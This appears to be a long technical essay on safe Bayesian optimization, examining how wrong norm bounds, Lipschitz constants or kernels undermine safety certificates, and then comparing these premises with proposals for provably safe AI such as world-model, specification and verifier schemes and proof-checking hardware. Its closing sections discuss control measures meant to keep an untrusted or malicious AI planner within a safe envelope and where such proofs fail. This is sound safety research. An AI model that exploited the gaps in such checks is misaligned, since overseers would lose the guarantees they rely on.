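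Fiedler and colleagues selected this function because it showed many violations. They consider the selection fair because a safety guarantee has to hold for every function it covers. That is a good reason when testing whether a setting is safe, but the resulting violation rates describe a bad case, not a typical one. The results for all 100 functions give a fuller picture. All figures are percentages, and final performance is how far the algorithm's final choice got from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum, as a share of the distance between them.

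| Setting | Runs that never started | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is 0.86 per cent, below the 1 per cent that δ allows. But the certificate guarantees at most 1 per cent for each function separately, and on the worst function the rate was 13 times as high. Someone who tested this setting on many functions and looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the certificate was holding.

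The table also shows why users may end up with bounds that are too low. With B = 2.5, nearly every run started and final performance was better than with the correct norm. An engineer who adjusts B until the tuning works well will probably settle on a value that is too small, and on most functions nothing will go wrong.

LoSBO had no violations and the best performance, but it had a valid Lipschitz constant, which Fiedler and colleagues could calculate because they had generated the functions themselves. Nobody can do that for a real machine, and the zero in this row does not show how LoSBO behaves when L is too low.

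### When the bound is too high

An overestimate of B keeps the guarantee valid but can stop the algorithm from exploring. In the simulations, more than two thirds of the runs never started when B was 20, twice the true norm. Even with the correct norm, 30 per cent never started, and no run violated the constraint, although δ allowed a violation in one run out of a hundred. In the pendulum example, raising B from 2 to 3 left no new gain that SafeOpt could certify.

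Setting the norm bound too high does harm partly because of the formula for β. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares a Gaussian process band with bounds computed by convex optimization from the norm bound, the data and a firm limit on the noise. In one test, doubling the assumed norm bound from 1,200 to 2,400 widened the Gaussian process band from 1,090 to 2,158 on average, but the optimized bounds only from 20.3 to 24.4. With a better calculation, a generous norm bound need not make the uncertainty bounds much wider, at least when the noise has a known limit.

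The user still has to know what counts as a generous bound, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently say what a "very conservative" norm would be in a given application. With a Lipschitz constant, an engineer who believes that the clearance changes by at most 3 cm per unit can assume 6 cm to be careful, knowing that this halves the distance each reading certifies. Doubling the norm bound B offers no comparable margin. In the earlier illustration, the smallest norm that fits the same 2 cm change ranged from 1.4 to 20, depending on the distance between the gains, so B = 10 may be about seven times as large as necessary or only half as large as necessary.

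### A kernel with the wrong length scale

The norm is defined relative to a kernel, so choosing the wrong kernel can also make the assumed bound B wrong. Fiedler and colleagues point out that even the right family of kernels may not be enough if its length scale ℓ is wrong.

For kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, we can calculate the norm of f from frequencies. The squared norm adds up the strength of each frequency in f, divided by the strength of the same frequency in the kernel. A kernel with a long length scale contains almost no high frequencies, so rapid variation in f makes the norm very large.

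Suppose the clearance exceeds expectation by exp(−x²/2) cm, a smooth bump 1 cm high around gain 0. For the squared exponential kernel, the calculation gives

‖f‖² = 1 / (ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)) for ℓ < √2.

The norm is 1 when ℓ = 1 and 1.9 when ℓ = 1.4. Once ℓ reaches √2 ≈ 1.41, the sum is infinite and f is no longer in the RKHS. A user who chooses ℓ = 1.5 cannot fix the mistake by raising B, because no finite B is large enough. This happens even though the bump is an ordinary smooth function and ℓ = 1.5 is only 50 per cent too long.

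A length scale that is too short instead makes each experiment certify less, because the model's uncertainty rises quickly with distance from each measurement. The bump stays in the RKHS, with a norm of 1.2 at ℓ = 0.5.

Fiedler and colleagues tested both errors with Matérn kernels, a family that allows rougher functions than the squared exponential. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, a wrong length scale never removes a function from the RKHS, but making it four times too long can multiply the function's norm by up to eight, so a value of B that was correct for the true kernel may be far too low. In the test with a length scale four times too long, they report safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average. Either figure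 is about ten times the 1 per cent that δ allowed. When the length scale was a fifth of the correct value, the main effect was weaker performance.

A false premise does not always lead to an accident. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from a Matérn-3/2 kernel and gave SafeOpt a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale. Such functions are generally not smooth enough for the squared exponential's RKHS, so no value of B was valid, yet the results looked much the same as with the correct kernel. They suspect that the length scale mattered more than the type of kernel. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) had already shown that the error bounds degrade only gradually for certain mismatches. To rely on this result, a user would have to know which kind of mismatch is present.

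*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a barrier function to separate safe states from unsafe ones. According to the paper, if the kernel is too simple to represent the true dynamics and barrier, the guarantee holds only for their best approximation within the RKHS. How much this implies about the real system depends on an approximation error that the user does not know.

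### Why the output gives no warning

The algorithm's output looks the same whether or not the premise about B is true. For a fixed kernel and noise setting, the standard deviation σ(x) depends only on which inputs the algorithm has tried, and β depends only on those inputs, B, δ and the noise level. The readings therefore shift the centre of the band but don't change its width. If engineers try the same gains on two pendulums, they get bands of exactly the same width, even if one pendulum's clearance is nearly constant and the other's drops sharply between two of the gains.

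The stated confidence does not change either. In the simulations, SafeOpt ran with δ = 0.01 for both B = 2.5 and B = 10, so a user would have read the same "99 per cent" in both cases. If anything, the results look better with the false value, B = 2.5, because the band is narrower and the safe set is larger.

SafeOpt also cannot correct a lower bound that is too high at some input, because later readings can only tighten its bounds. Inputs that entered the safe set because of that bound stay there.

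Many implementations also refit the length scale to the data during the run. The certificate is then harder to interpret because the norm that B limits changes from round to round. According to Fiedler and colleagues, theoretical guarantees for this practice are emerging only slowly.

### Practice in 2026

The 2024 simulations used synthetic functions with a single input. The method that generated them tends to produce rather bumpy functions, which Fiedler and colleagues found harder for the error bounds to cover than functions built as weighted sums of kernels. The simulated failure rates therefore do not predict those of real machines. In other respects the test was lenient, because the kernel, the noise variance and the Lipschitz constant were all valid, which is rarely the case in engineering practice.

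Practice has changed little since then. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) wrote that, to their knowledge, every application of safe Bayesian optimization used a heuristic instead of the norm bound. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications set β to a constant, such as 2 or 3. They acknowledge that this often invalidates the guarantee but say it may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Their examples of safe Bayesian optimization applied to hardware include quadrotors, rotational drives, a Furuta pendulum and legged robots.

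The kernel is also largely chosen by custom. The most common choice is a Matérn-3/2 kernel with a short length scale, which errs on the cautious side. Wischnewski and colleagues had safety violations on a race car when the kernel's parameters were misspecified, in a study that Menn and colleagues note tuned only one parameter. Partly in response to these violations, many later studies kept the kernel's parameters fixed during the run. Stenger and colleagues observe that it is not always clear how to choose those fixed values for a function that is truly unknown.

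Theoretical work still takes the norm as given. The safe tuning method of Tokmak and colleagues assumes that the user knows it, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known upper bound. Wenzel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that such a bound is rarely available in practice. Practitioners replace the bound that the theorems require with a constant that no theorem justifies.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude from their simulations and the successful applications together that in practice SafeOpt and its relatives explore cautiously but do not ensure hard safety constraints. Caution may be enough if a bad trial only wastes laboratory time. But researchers have also used algorithms of this type to program deep brain stimulation, where a bad trial can harm a patient. In such cases, the user needs a bound that can be defended before the first trial. Replacing B with a Lipschitz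 constant makes that easier, but Stenger and colleagues note that finding a valid Lipschitz constant is not trivial either.

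## Can the bound be learned from data or replaced by a better assumption?

Readings of an unknown function can never establish an upper limit on its slope or norm, so a method that does not ask the user for such a limit must either make a different assumption or offer a weaker guarantee.

### The hidden dip

Suppose engineers measure a function f with a perfect sensor at the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Let g be a second function that equals f everywhere except between 0.41 and 0.49, where

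g(x) = f(x) − (1 − |x − 0.45|/0.04).

The function g equals f except for a V-shaped dip that is 1 deep at x = 0.45 and ends 0.04 away on either side. The nearest measured inputs are 0.05 from the centre, so f and g produce identical readings. The sides of the dip have a slope of 1/0.04 = 25. If f equals 0.8 everywhere and the safety threshold is 0, every input is safe under f, but x = 0.45 is unsafe under g because g falls to −0.2 there.

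The same construction works for any finite set of readings. Pick an input c that nobody has measured, and let r be its distance from the nearest measured input. Choose a depth D and a half-width w smaller than r, and subtract D·(1 − |x − c|/w) from f wherever this expression is positive. The readings stay the same. Between the centre of the dip and its edge, the new function rises by at least D − L·w over a distance of w, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Its own Lipschitz constant is therefore at least D/w − L, which becomes as large as one likes as w shrinks. ∎

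Noise does not help, because the sensor adds its errors to the same true values in both cases. Choosing the inputs one at a time doesn't help either, because an algorithm that gets identical readings chooses the same next input. A finer grid would reveal this particular dip, but with inputs 0.01 apart, a dip of half-width 0.004 and slope 250 would still be missed. In a flat function, a dip of depth 1 that fits between inputs 0.1 apart needs a slope of at least 20 somewhere. The engineers could therefore rule it out with the original grid if they knew that no slope exceeds 20, but that is the kind of limit they were trying to learn.

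Readings can therefore refute a Lipschitz constant but never confirm one. Researchers in global optimization and control have long had methods for estimating Lipschitz constants from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject these methods for problems with hard safety constraints, because every reading used in the estimate would already have to be safe.

The RKHS norm has the same problem. The V-shaped dip has kinks, so it does not belong to the family of the squared exponential kernel, but a smooth dip does the same job. Let s be the simplest function through a set of exact readings, and let σ(c) be the model's standard deviation at an unmeasured input c. Section 2's proof of the error bound used the function

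h(x) = k(x, c) − Σᵢ wᵢk(x, xᵢ),

where wᵢ are the weights with which the model predicts the value at c. With exact readings, h is zero at every measured input, equals σ(c)² at c and has norm σ(c). The function s − D·h/σ(c)² therefore fits all the readings and lies D below the prediction at c. Because s and h are orthogonal in the RKHS, their squared norms add up:

‖s − D·h/σ(c)²‖² = ‖s‖² + D²/σ(c)².

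In the pendulum example, the expected clearance is 4 cm, the one exact reading is 5 cm and ℓ = 1. Here s has norm 1, and the standard deviation one unit from the reading is 0.80 cm. A function that fits the reading but dips 3 cm below the prediction at that point has a norm of 3.9. The norm grows without limit as the dip deepens, so the reading is compatible with every norm from 1 upwards.

### Why confidence bands cannot adapt to smoothness

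Statisticians have studied this obstacle as a question about *adaptation*. An adaptive confidence band would be narrow for smooth functions and wide for rough ones, without the user saying which kind the function is. Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that such adaptation is impossible for the usual smoothness classes.

His proof starts from a general inequality. Suppose an interval must contain the function's value at c with probability at least 1 − α, for every function in a class that also contains all weighted averages of its members. Take two functions from the class whose values at c differ by ω. Let η measure how well the data can distinguish them, from 0 if the data have the same distribution in both cases to 2 if the data always reveal which function is the true one. The expected length of the interval is then at least

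(1 − α − η/4)·ω.

For the hidden dip, ω = 1 and η = 0, so a 95 per cent interval at x = 0.45 must have an average length of at least 0.95, even if the true function is the flat one. This is because f, g and all their weighted averages give the same readings, but their values at 0.45 fill a range of length 1. The interval must contain each of these values with probability at least 0.95, so on average it contains at least 95 per cent of the range.

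More data shortens the interval, but only at the rate for the roughest functions the user's assumption allows. If the user assumes only a bound on the kth derivative, Low shows that the expected length shrinks no faster than n^(−k/(2k+1)), where n is the number of observations, even when the true function is infinitely differentiable. For k = 1, a thousand times as much data makes the interval 10 times shorter. With a bound on the second derivative, the same increase would make it about 16 times shorter, but the user cannot verify from data that this bound holds.

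Predictions can adapt to unknown smoothness even though intervals cannot, because some estimators achieve nearly the best possible accuracy for each level of smoothness without being given the level. But, as Low points out, it may still be impossible to tell from the data how accurate a given estimate is. A Gaussian process may thus predict the pendulum's clearance very accurately at an untried gain while leaving the engineers no valid way to determine that accuracy from the data.

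Some assumptions about a function's shape permit adaptation. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) notes that the shortest intervals for ordinary smoothness classes depend on parameters that users do not know in most applications. For monotone functions, which only rise or only fall, Hengartner and Stark constructed intervals in 1995 that adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness. A monotone function cannot have a hidden dip, because its value between two measured inputs lies between the two measured values. If the pendulum's clearance only falls as the gain rises, one safe gain certifies every lower gain without a Lipschitz constant. It does not certify any higher gain, because the clearance could drop abruptly just beyond the highest gain tried.

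### Self-similarity

A second way to restore adaptation is to exclude functions whose roughness is hard to detect. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016) traces this idea to Picard and Tribouley, who used it in 2000 for confidence intervals at single points, and to Giné and Nickl, who extended it in 2010 to whole bands. The condition they used, *self-similarity*, requires a function's behaviour at coarse scales to reveal how rough it is at fine scales.

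Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant B, and its value at each input is replaced by its average over a surrounding window of width v. The largest error this causes is at most proportional to B·v. Self-similarity requires the error to also be at least εB·v, for some constant ε > 0, for all windows below a certain width. If ε = 0.1 and such a window of width 0.1 gives an error of 0.05, then B can be at most 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5.

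A flat function with a very narrow dip violates this condition. A dip of depth 1 and half-width 0.0004 has a slope of 2,500. For a window of width 0.1, the condition then requires an error of at least 0.1 × 2,500 × 0.1 = 25, but the actual error cannot exceed 1.

The user now has to supply ε. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2018) proved that no band can learn this constant from the data. Up to a constant factor, the best band is as wide as the one a user who knew B would get by replacing B with B/ε. For Lipschitz functions, the width grows as ε^(−1/3), so a cautious user who makes ε eight times smaller doubles the width. The band stays this wide even if the true function satisfies the condition with a much larger ε.

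*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) points out that users can compute Giné and Nickl's bands without choosing any such parameters, but that the bands are valid only for families of functions that the parameters define. Anyone who uses the bands therefore makes the choice implicitly, just as a SafeOpt user who sets β = 2 implicitly limits the norm. The same paper argues that self-similar functions are typical members of their smoothness class and that its version of the condition is as weak as adaptation allows. That may be enough for a statistician who analyses many ordinary data sets, but an engineer with one machine needs to know whether that machine's function is typical, which the data cannot show.

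### Estimating the norm

Safe tuning methods that don't require a known norm bound face the same limits. The algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm during the run. After each experiment, it generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's family that fit the readings up to noise. It computes their norms and discards some of the largest. It then sets B to the largest remaining norm or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. With the paper's settings, the theory allows it to discard just under 80 of the norms.

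The method replaces the known bound with the assumption that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If this holds, the entire run is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the allowed chance that the estimate is too low. This guarantee has confidence 1 − κ, where κ allows for an unrepresentative sample of random functions. The experiments used γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.01, so the guaranteed probability of safety was 89 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for SafeOpt with a correct norm bound and the same δ.

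In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low in only two cases. But these functions were random weighted sums of kernels, much like the functions used to make the estimate, so the premise was roughly true by design. On a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm improved the controller over 30 rounds without an unsafe experiment.

For a real machine, the user's choices determine what the random functions look like. Each function is a weighted sum of kernels. Some weights are set to make the function fit the readings, and the algorithm draws the rest uniformly between −1 and 1. The part of the norm that the readings leave open is proportional to the width of this range, so choosing the range is much like choosing B. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that the true function comes from. They say that their premise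 amounts to a "sampling oracle" and that the method is essentially Bayesian.

They also expect functions to be least smooth in unsafe regions, where the algorithm must not take readings. To avoid excessive caution, they compute separate norms for small cubes around the inputs already tried. This lets the algorithm explore faster, but the premise must then hold in every cube, including those that reach towards the unsafe region.

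Wenzel and colleagues instead extrapolate the norm from a trend. They take readings on finer and finer grids, and for each grid they compute the simplest function that passes through the readings. The norm of this function rises towards the true norm as the grid gets finer. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of the grid spacing. One algorithm fits a curve to the computed norms and extends it to a spacing of zero. Another adds up the increases expected on still finer grids to estimate an upper bound.

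On test functions with known norms, the estimates were very accurate. For sin(2πx) and the roughest of three Matérn kernels, the true norm is 4.49880, and the two algorithms gave 4.49859 and 4.49873. Wenzel and colleagues state that the second algorithm always returned an upper bound, but this result is slightly below the true norm. Although the difference hardly matters in practice, it shows that the output is an estimate and not a proven bound. Wenzel and colleagues also call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" when applied to finitely many points.

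The method excludes a hidden dip by assuming that the trend on the grids used so far continues on finer ones, which resembles self-similarity. The extra smoothness does not exclude one, because a dip can be both narrow and perfectly smooth. The method also needs exact readings and safe access to the whole range, with up to 513 points for functions of one input and 6,561 for functions of two. That is too many experiments to run on a fragile machine. The requirements are realistic when the unknown function is a computation, such as a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. Wenzel and colleagues tested their method on such a program for a simulated chemical reactor. They used the estimated norm to bound the approximation error and found no violation of the bound on a grid of 10,000 points.

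### Changing the kind of guarantee

LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant L and replaces the norm bound with a firm limit E on sensor error. If its assumptions hold, it rules out every unsafe trial.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* presents a method that limits only the share of unsafe trials and adjusts its caution based on the outcomes of earlier trials. In the usual form of online conformal prediction, a violation widens the uncertainty band and a safe trial narrows it slightly. With a target rate of 5 per cent, the correction after a violation is 19 times as large as after a safe trial, so the corrections balance when one trial in twenty is unsafe.

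This method does not rule out the hidden dip. It may try an input inside the dip, count the violation and choose later inputs more cautiously. The paper calls its guarantee assumption-free, but only in the sense that it assumes nothing about the constraint function. The user still needs a safe starting set and feedback on the safety of every trial. If the sensor is noisy, the user must also know how likely large errors are, and the limit on the violation rate then holds only with probability 1 − δ.

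The allowed rate has to be high enough to permit at least one violation. Suppose the limit is 4 per cent and the run has 20 trials. The limit then allows 0.8 violations, which means none. Without any assumption about the function, every input outside the starting set might be unsafe, so a method that keeps to this limit can never leave the starting set. **Some assumption about the function is necessary for exploration without violations.**

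The 2026 method from the pendulum experiment in section 1 expresses that assumption as a distribution. Tokmak and colleagues build each random function as a randomly weighted sum of shapes that the user chooses, then adjust it to fit the readings. At every input, the uncertainty band runs from the lowest to the highest value among the sampled functions. In one example, the general theorem required 21,338 functions, while a refined version of the argument needed 674 for the final band. The user may choose shapes with jumps, so the method can handle functions that have no Lipschitz constant.

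If the true function comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones, then the next trial is safe with probability at least 1 − ν, with confidence 1 − κ. The stated settings are ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, so each trial had a guaranteed safety probability of 90 per cent. The theorem covers one trial at a time, and adding up the allowed failure probabilities over 20 trials gives 200 per cent, so it guarantees nothing about the whole run. To guarantee 99 per cent for the whole run in this way, ν would have to be 0.0005. It is encouraging that the real pendulum had no violations, but the theorem did not guarantee that result.

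This method accounts for hidden dips only to the extent that the user's distribution produces them. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

The table compares the methods. It omits the safe starting set, which every tuning method needs.

| Method | What the user no longer supplies | What the user assumes instead | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
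| Norm estimate from random functions, Tokmak and colleagues | B | The true norm and the random functions' norms come from the same distribution | The whole run is safe with probability 0.89, at 99 per cent confidence |
| Norm estimate from a trend, Wenzel and colleagues | B | The function is smoother than the kernel requires, exact readings are safe everywhere, and the trend continues on finer grids | No proven bound from finitely many readings |
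| LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues | B | L is valid, as in SafeOpt, and no sensor error exceeds E | No trial is unsafe |
| *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* | Any limit on the constraint function | Each trial reveals whether it was safe, and some violations are tolerable | The share of unsafe trials stays below a chosen limit |
| Bands from sampled functions, Tokmak and colleagues | B and L | The function comes from a distribution that the user can sample | Each trial is safe with probability 0.9, at 99.9 per cent confidence |

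Researchers can also replace assumptions about noise while keeping the norm bound. A 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues works with different noise models and drops the requirement that large errors be rare, as long as the user can draw samples from the noise distribution.

### Is a slope limit a better premise than a norm?

Even if every method needs some premise that the readings cannot confirm, replacing one premise with another can still be worthwhile. Engineers have evidence besides the readings, and they can use more of it to assess some premises than others.

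Suppose a trolley starts braking 3 m from a wall, from a speed v of at most 2 m/s. The engineers want to know how the remaining clearance depends on v, but they know only that the deceleration a(v) at each speed is at least 1 m/s². By the laws of motion, the stopping distance grows by v/a(v) metres for each additional m/s of speed. This rate is at most 2, so L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the clearance, even though the engineers don't know the function itself.

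Other people can check this argument without running the trolley towards the wall, by looking up its top speed or testing the brake in an open space. Someone may also object that a wet floor could halve the deceleration, in which case L would have to be 4.

The same physical knowledge gives no value for B. If the deceleration is exactly 1 m/s² at every speed, the clearance is the parabola 3 − v²/2, which has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. Any function with a finite norm under this kernel is bounded in absolute value by that norm, and if it matches a parabola on an interval, it matches it everywhere. A parabola is unbounded, so no such function can match one even on an interval. Under the Matérn-3/2 kernel the norm is finite, but it also depends on the second derivative of the clearance, so the engineers would have to know how quickly the deceleration changes with speed.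 They cannot work this out from a minimum deceleration.

Control engineers also have long experience with Lipschitz assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues cite 2004 work by Milanese and Novara that derives uncertainty bounds from a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on noise, and they point out that the constant has a clear practical meaning as a bound on the rate of change. This gives engineers a way to argue about the value of L before the first trial and makes a mistake easier to find, but it does not make a particular value of L more likely to be true than a particular value of B.

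A distribution over functions is also easier to inspect than a norm, because the user can plot a few dozen samples and ask an engineer whether they look plausible. However, the safety of a trial often depends on rare functions with sudden drops, which may not appear in the plots.

The main objection to relying on L is that users usually do not know it. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) make this point about both L and the noise limit in *PACSBO*, an earlier version of the norm-estimation method, and call estimating L "a delicate problem in itself". Tokmak and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods for bounding L or the norm from data are either heuristics or give guarantees that average over a distribution of possible functions. The hidden dip explains why data-driven methods cannot do better for a single fixed function. Wenzel and colleagues add that engineers who rely on geometric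 limits such as L can no longer use much of the theory of kernel methods.

Even a valid L may be too large to be useful. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a setting a at every step. If the deviation starts at 1, it is a¹⁰⁰⁰ after 1,000 steps, which is 0.37 for a = 0.999 and 2.7 for a = 1.001. The average slope between these two settings is about 1,200, while the slope at a = 0.9 is almost zero. A Lipschitz constant for the whole range must be at least as large as the steepest slope, so LoSBO could take only tiny steps even where the function is almost flat. Many controllers have such a boundary between stable and unstable settings.

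Fiedler and colleagues mention high-fidelity simulation as another source for L. Simulation avoids unsafe trials, but finitely many simulated runs can miss a dip just as real ones can, and the result applies to the machine only if the simulation is accurate. A Lipschitz constant is therefore a better premise than B when a physical argument limits the slope and the limit is small enough to permit exploration. Without such an argument, an engineer who guesses L is no better off than one who guesses B.

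## Which premises do proposals for provably safe AI rest on?

Any proof that an AI system is safe needs a premise about the system's surroundings, which has the same role as B or L in safe exploration. For the braking trolley, that premise came from the laws of motion. Proposals for provably safe AI need comparable arguments about power grids, laboratories and sometimes people. They also need premises about what counts as harm and about the program that checks the proof.

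### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that combine an AI system with three components:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *specification*, which is a formal statement of which outcomes count as acceptable;
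- a *verifier*, which is a procedure that checks whether the AI system meets the specification within the world model.

One of their examples is a household robot. In a simplified version, an AI planner proposes the robot's moves, each lasting half a second. The specification is that the robot must not move while a person is less than 0.5 m away. In the world model, the robot moves at most 1 m/s and stops instantly, a person moves at most 2 m/s, and a sensor reports the true distance between them. This distance can shrink by at most (1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 m during one move, so the verifier approves a move only if the nearest person is at least 2 m away. Otherwise, the robot stands still. If the world model is right, the robot always meets the specification, whatever the planner proposes.

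This world model allows every path the person could walk within the speed limit, instead of predicting one, and the verifier has to cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, called *nondeterminism*, for human behaviour in general. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

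Their formal definition writes a world model as a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

The world model m returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state for each state of the world in S and each action in A. A specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model m. For the robot, this number could be the highest probability of a violation on any permitted path, which is 0. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted range.

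Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component separately by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models run from having no model, through simulators learned by a neural network, to models that follow provably from the laws of physics. Verification ranges from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read. A verifier of the highest grade can therefore prove that harm is impossible inside a simulator whose accuracy nobody has established.

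The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Omissions are hard to detect using the model alone. If the floor slopes, the robot may keep rolling after the command to stop, but a model without slopes does not predict this.

Engineers can include their uncertainty about the world model in the safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that moves twice a second around the clock makes 172,800 moves a day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for one day is 84 per cent, and a guarantee of 99 per cent would need an ε of about one in 17 million. The proof provides no evidence for the value of ε. Roughly 300 days of operation without a model error would support the smaller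 value with 95 per cent confidence, if errors are independent and future days resemble the test days.

### How the components match those of safe exploration

The robot's certificate is a Lipschitz argument in time. The distance to the person changes by at most 3 m per second, just as the pendulum's clearance was assumed to change by at most 3 cm per unit of gain. The other components also have counterparts:

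| Guaranteed Safe AI | Safe exploration | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A kernel with the norm bound B, or a Lipschitz constant L, plus a limit on noise | Speed limits, instant stops and an accurate sensor |
| Specification | The threshold h | No movement within 0.5 m of a person |
| Verifier | The rule for the safe set, which in SafeOpt includes the confidence multiplier β | Approve a move only if the nearest person is at least 2 m away |
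| AI system | The part of the algorithm that picks the next trial from the safe set | The planner |

The robot stays safe even when the planner choosing its actions is bad or malicious, just as LoSBO stays safe when the Gaussian process guiding its choices is wrong.

The comparison fails because B is a single number, whereas a world model has many parts. An engineer who has the right kernel but doubts B can raise it and accept slower exploration. The robot's assumed maximum speed for people can also be raised. If it goes from 2 to 4 m/s, the robot moves only when everyone is at least 3 m away. At 10 m/s the distance is 6 m, and the robot would hardly ever move in most homes. But raising a number in the model can't make up for the missing slope. The nearest equivalent in safe exploration is a function outside the kernel's family, for which no finite B is large enough.

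Human behavior is especially hard to model when an AI system affects people through information. Physiology limits how fast a person can run, but no comparable law limits what someone may do after reading a chatbot's advice. If the world model allows every possible reaction, any answer could lead a reader to do harm, so the verifier can't approve any answer. If the model allows only reasonable reactions, the certificate depends on a claim about human psychology. SafeOpt also needs assumptions about the function it optimizes, because without them it could never leave its starting set.

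The surroundings can also change in response to the AI system, whereas safe exploration usually assumes that the function stays the same during learning. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety tests. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations routinely.

A specification is harder to write when it must rule out harm in general than when it only sets a threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a new drug leaves a patient with a quality of life of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard drug would have given 0.7 and no treatment 0.4. The new drug is harmful if the default is standard care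 but not if it is no treatment, and measurement cannot show which default is right.

The formula for β is a theorem that holds after any number of readings, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept verifiers whose estimates become correct only with unlimited computation. After a finite time, such a verifier may have missed the one dangerous case, just as a grid of measurements can miss a dip between its points.

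### Making harm physically impossible

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose secure hardware that checks for a proof of compliance before it permits an action, which they call a *provable contract*. Graphics processors would run only code that carries a proof of its safety, and DNA synthesis machines would also need a proof to operate. They write that it would then be "provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, likewise describes the goal as making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

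People would not need to understand the AI system or its proofs, because an untrusted AI could search for a proof and a simple program would check it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for the Metamath proof language. Tegmark's talk gives a small example of the whole process. A neural network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool turned what the network had learned into ordinary code, and a verification language proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. This proof needed no world model because addition is a mathematical operation.

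Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that systems without a safety proof are dangerous. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. They conclude that, since computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

For a computer that the axioms describe completely, this is correct in principle, because checking every state would be a proof. But Kang and Kim point out that a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states. At 300 bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The conclusion does not follow for physical systems. Without a Lipschitz constant, one reading from the pendulum cannot prove that a neighbouring gain is safe. This means that *some* machine with the same reading would be unsafe at that gain, but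 this pendulum may still be safe there.

The claim of physical impossibility also depends on how well the hardware matches its description. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among their open problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key challenge is to bound the error. This bound has the same role as B, since the proof applies to the real device only if the error stays below it. They also ask for proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack, and for ways to trust sensors that an attacker might manipulate.

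Even a perfect description of the hardware would rely on physics being right. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories appear completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This reply is strong because decades of experiments support those theories under everyday conditions. However, they add that physics alone does not determine, for example, whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

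### What an accepted proof leaves open

Kang and Kim list four conditions that even an accepted safety proof depends on: a sound verifier, a consistent theory, adequate definitions and a model that fits the deployed system.

The verifier is a program, so its soundness is another claim about every possible input. Engineers can gain confidence in its soundness by running a second, independent verifier or by keeping the core small enough for people to inspect. If the theory used in the proofs is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

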